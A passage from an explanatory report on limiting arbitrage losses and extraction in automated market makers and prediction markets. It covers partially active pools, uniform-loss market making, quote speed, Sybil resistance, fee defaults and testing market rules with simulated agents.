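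Defensive rebalancing still involves a race, because the transfers must go through before an arbitrageur's trade. The proof assumes that they do. No existing pool supports these transfers. A pool can easily check that a proposal does not reduce its product, but checking that the proposal is the best one would be expensive on Ethereum. The pools might have to trust an outside party to calculate the best proposal.

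### Keeping part of a pool in reserve

A partially active pool needs no outside party. At the start of each block, it sets aside part of its funds and trades only with the rest. If the example pool trades with half, each purchase by an arbitrageur raises its price about twice as much. The first 2.33 ether then cost an average of about 2,098 dollars each instead of 2,048. The rest of the price correction can only happen in later blocks.

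If λ is the active share and the pool charges no fee, Ko and Jeong show that a pool with equal values of two assets loses

σ² × *V*/(8(2 − λ))

per unit of time, where σ is volatility and *V* is the pool's value. With half the funds active, the example pool's daily loss falls from 125 dollars to about 83. However small the active share, the loss can't fall below half its original level, and the price gets less accurate as the share shrinks.

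Ko and Jeong also simulated a pool with fees and ordinary traders, who could use a rival pool instead. At a fee of 0.3 percent, making 55 percent of the funds active cut arbitrage losses by 40 percent and revenue from ordinary traders by 12 percent. The table shows the average profit, over 10,000 blocks, of a pool that started with 20,000 dollars.

| Fee | Best active share | Profit at that share | Profit with all funds active |
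|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 35% | $125 | −$264 |
| 0.30% | 55% | $341 | $217 |
| 0.60% | 75% | $436 | $410 |
| 1.00% | 80% | $391 | $381 |

An ordinary pool that doubled its fee from 0.3 to 0.6 percent would do better than a partially active pool that kept the lower fee. Holding funds back adds only about 6 percent at the best fee, but it is more useful where competition keeps fees low. The simulation leaves out price jumps, network fees and any reaction by other exchanges, and Ko and Jeong say that arbitrageurs' costs could materially change the result.

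### Spreading the subsidy in a prediction market

Hanson's scoring rule limits how much a prediction market's sponsor can lose in total, but it doesn't control when or at which prices the losses occur. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) describes pools that lose the same fraction of their value per unit of new information, whatever the current price.

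The right formula depends on how the probability moves. In a sports match, the result might depend on a score difference that drifts randomly until the end. The constant-product rule, which Manifold uses, suits such a market poorly. By the paper's formulas, a constant-product pool loses value per dollar almost three times as fast at a probability of 99 percent as at 50 percent. This gives liquidity providers a reason to withdraw just as the result becomes clear, which a uniform-loss pool removes. Moallemi and colleagues also prove that, among all pool formulas for a given kind of price movement, the uniform one has the lowest worst-case loss rate.

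Withdrawing funds on a schedule spreads the loss over time. Suppose a sponsor has 1,000 dollars, a market on such a match lasts ten hours, and the sponsor wants an expected loss of 25 dollars an hour. The sponsor starts by putting 500 dollars into the pool and keeping the rest in cash. The sponsor then withdraws funds so that the pool's depth shrinks in proportion to the square root of the remaining time, reaching half its original level after seven and a half hours. The expected loss totals 250 dollars, and traders have a reason to correct the price throughout the match.

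This approach doesn't fix a bad opening price. The theory assumes the pool starts at the fair probability, so a sponsor who opens every market at 50 percent still pays the first bot to correct the price. The theory also assumes that prices move without jumps, but a single announcement often settles a political question. Moallemi and colleagues leave testing against real market data to future work.

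### Faster quotes and screened orders

A market maker who can't update a price every second might protect it by refusing orders from people who already know the new price. Adadurov and colleagues calculate how much refusal would make up for a slower quote. They call an order informed if it comes from someone who has seen the latest outside price. The market maker breaks even when

(1 − θ) × *s* = θ × (1 − η) × *A*

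where *s* is half the gap between its buying and selling prices, θ is the share of potential orders that are informed, and η is the fraction of informed orders that it refuses. *A* is the average loss per informed order, counting only price moves larger than *s*. The left side is the income from ordinary customers, and the right side is the loss to informed ones.

The researchers compared one-second and twelve-second quotes using Binance prices for ether from June to August 2026. The price did not change in 73 percent of seconds, so a one-second quote was seldom out of date. The expected price move over one second was 84.5 percent smaller than over twelve. A market maker with twelve-second quotes would therefore have to refuse at least 84.5 percent of informed orders to offer the same prices as one with one-second quotes. The standard assumption of normally distributed price changes would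 have given 71.1 percent.

Even 84.5 percent is optimistic, because the main model assumes screening costs nothing and never turns away an ordinary customer. An open pool like Uniswap's can't screen orders, since its program must accept every valid one. Private market makers can screen, and the orders they refuse may go to the open pools, leaving those pools with a larger share of informed traders.

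An exchange can also protect slow quotes by briefly delaying incoming orders while letting market makers change their prices immediately. Adadurov and colleagues cite a model by Brolley and Cimon that shows a similar side effect, in which a delay on one exchange concentrates informed trading on the faster one. Quicker updates help the market as a whole more than screening does, because they reduce the number of outdated prices instead of sending informed traders elsewhere.

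### Paying for information

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't fully reflect all available information if gathering it costs money. If prices did, nobody who paid for information could earn the money back, so nobody would gather any. A market where informed traders can't profit would therefore soon have less accurate prices.

This limits how much extraction a designer should try to remove, but it doesn't justify every payment to a bot. In a batch auction, many arbitrageurs who have seen the same price on Binance bid away the profit, while a trader who alone knows something can still make the 238 dollars in the example. That profit is a flaw if the pool is meant to get truthful orders, but it also pays somebody to bring new information.

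### Fake identities and new settings

A designer might try to limit extraction by giving each participant a quota, such as one discounted trade a day. An automated agent can defeat this by opening a hundred accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Checking identity documents helps only if the market excludes anonymous users, and even then one owner can pay other people for the use of their names.

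Market rules hold up better when splitting an order or an account doesn't change the outcome. Hanson's scoring rule has this property, but partially active pools have it only within limits. If the pool recalculated its active share after every trade, a trader could split a purchase into tiny pieces and get the same price as in an ordinary pool. Ko and Jeong therefore allow only one recalculation per block. When each participant must receive a payment, requiring a deposit for each account at least makes duplicate accounts expensive.

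New rules also bring new settings, such as the length of a batch or the share of a pool to keep active. Some of the papers include defenses against exploits of the designs they propose. In an auction-managed pool, liquidity providers could wait for a large price move and withdraw before the manager could profit from it, so they must pay a small fee to leave. New bids take effect only after a delay, so no one can seize the manager's role just before a turbulent block and then keep rivals' trades out. In a partially active pool, someone could reach the reserved funds by depositing one asset and withdrawing both, so deposits must match the pool's proportions.

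Those papers identified these problems before anybody lost money, which is a better record than most deployed markets have. But each defense adds another number or rule that must be set correctly. The withdrawal fee can be less than 0.0013 percent when the maximum trading fee is 1 percent, but the delay must be long enough that nobody could plausibly control every block until it ends.

### Choosing defaults and subsidies

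Among the practical remedies, computing a default from its context has the strongest evidence, because losses nearly vanished for traders who kept Uniswap's computed slippage tolerance. The same approach could work for fees. *Optimal Fees for Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers* (2025) used simulations and market data to find the fee that earns liquidity providers the most. In normal conditions, the best fee was stable and competitive with the cost of trading on a centralized exchange, but in very volatile periods, a high fee prevented severe losses. A pool could therefore switch between two fees when volatility crosses a threshold, instead of adjusting the fee constantly.

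A prediction site could base its opening prices on bookmakers' odds or a language model's forecast. Hanson's rule can be used to calculate how much a good forecast would save the site, but no site has published a comparison with a 50 percent default. People may also manipulate the inputs to a calculated default. If a site opened markets at the odds from a small, thinly traded exchange, someone would have a reason to move those odds first.

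Designers can cap losses without predicting how agents will behave. The cap in Hanson's rule follows from its formula, and operators have used the rule in real markets. Maker's minimum auction price is a similar precaution. If agents can open as many subsidized markets as they like, a sponsor needs a cap on the total as well as on each market, though neither cap ensures that the money buys anything useful.

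The evidence for paying for results instead of activity is suggestive but not conclusive. It comes mainly from the simulation by Chen and colleagues and the abuse of Polymarket's rewards. No deployed market in these cases switched from one kind of payment to the other in a way that would isolate the effect.

Results can also be easy to manipulate. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin bets paid only for correct predictions, but some traders apparently made their predictions come true. A reward for results works only when changing the result costs more than the reward. It may also pay too little in a new market, which needs participants before there are any results to reward.

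### Testing rules with agents before launch

A designer could test a market by running AI agents on a copy of it before real money is at stake, though this is still mostly a proposal. Language-model experiments have already revealed behavior a designer might not expect, such as shopping agents that accept the first offer. The joint-design simulation by Chen and colleagues also showed that the best value for one setting can depend on the others. But these studies used invented markets, and nobody has checked whether such tests would have predicted losses in a real one.

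Testing a rule on old data is not enough. For example, CAISO checked a fix against bids from 2010, but that could not show what people would do once they had learned how the payment worked.

A useful test would need to reward agents for profit alone and give them many chances to experiment, a combination missing from the experiments with language-model agents. The agents should also be able to open several accounts. The designer would have to measure what the other participants lost, since an overall score can hide the damage, as it did in the simulation of payments for reports.

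Inverso and colleagues argue that simulation alone is not enough, because it tests only some of the possible sequences of events. They recommend writing the market's rules in a formal language so that a computer can prove some properties for every sequence, for example that no two orders that should trade with each other remain unmatched. The company Imandra already offers tools for this kind of reasoning about exchanges.

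Proofs of this kind work best for showing what the software does, but whether a rule rewards manipulation also depends on what participants want and what else they can trade. A complete proof that Polymarket's software would pay every Bitcoin bet correctly would not have revealed that someone might trade on Binance to change the result. Test agents could have found that strategy only if the simulation had included Binance.
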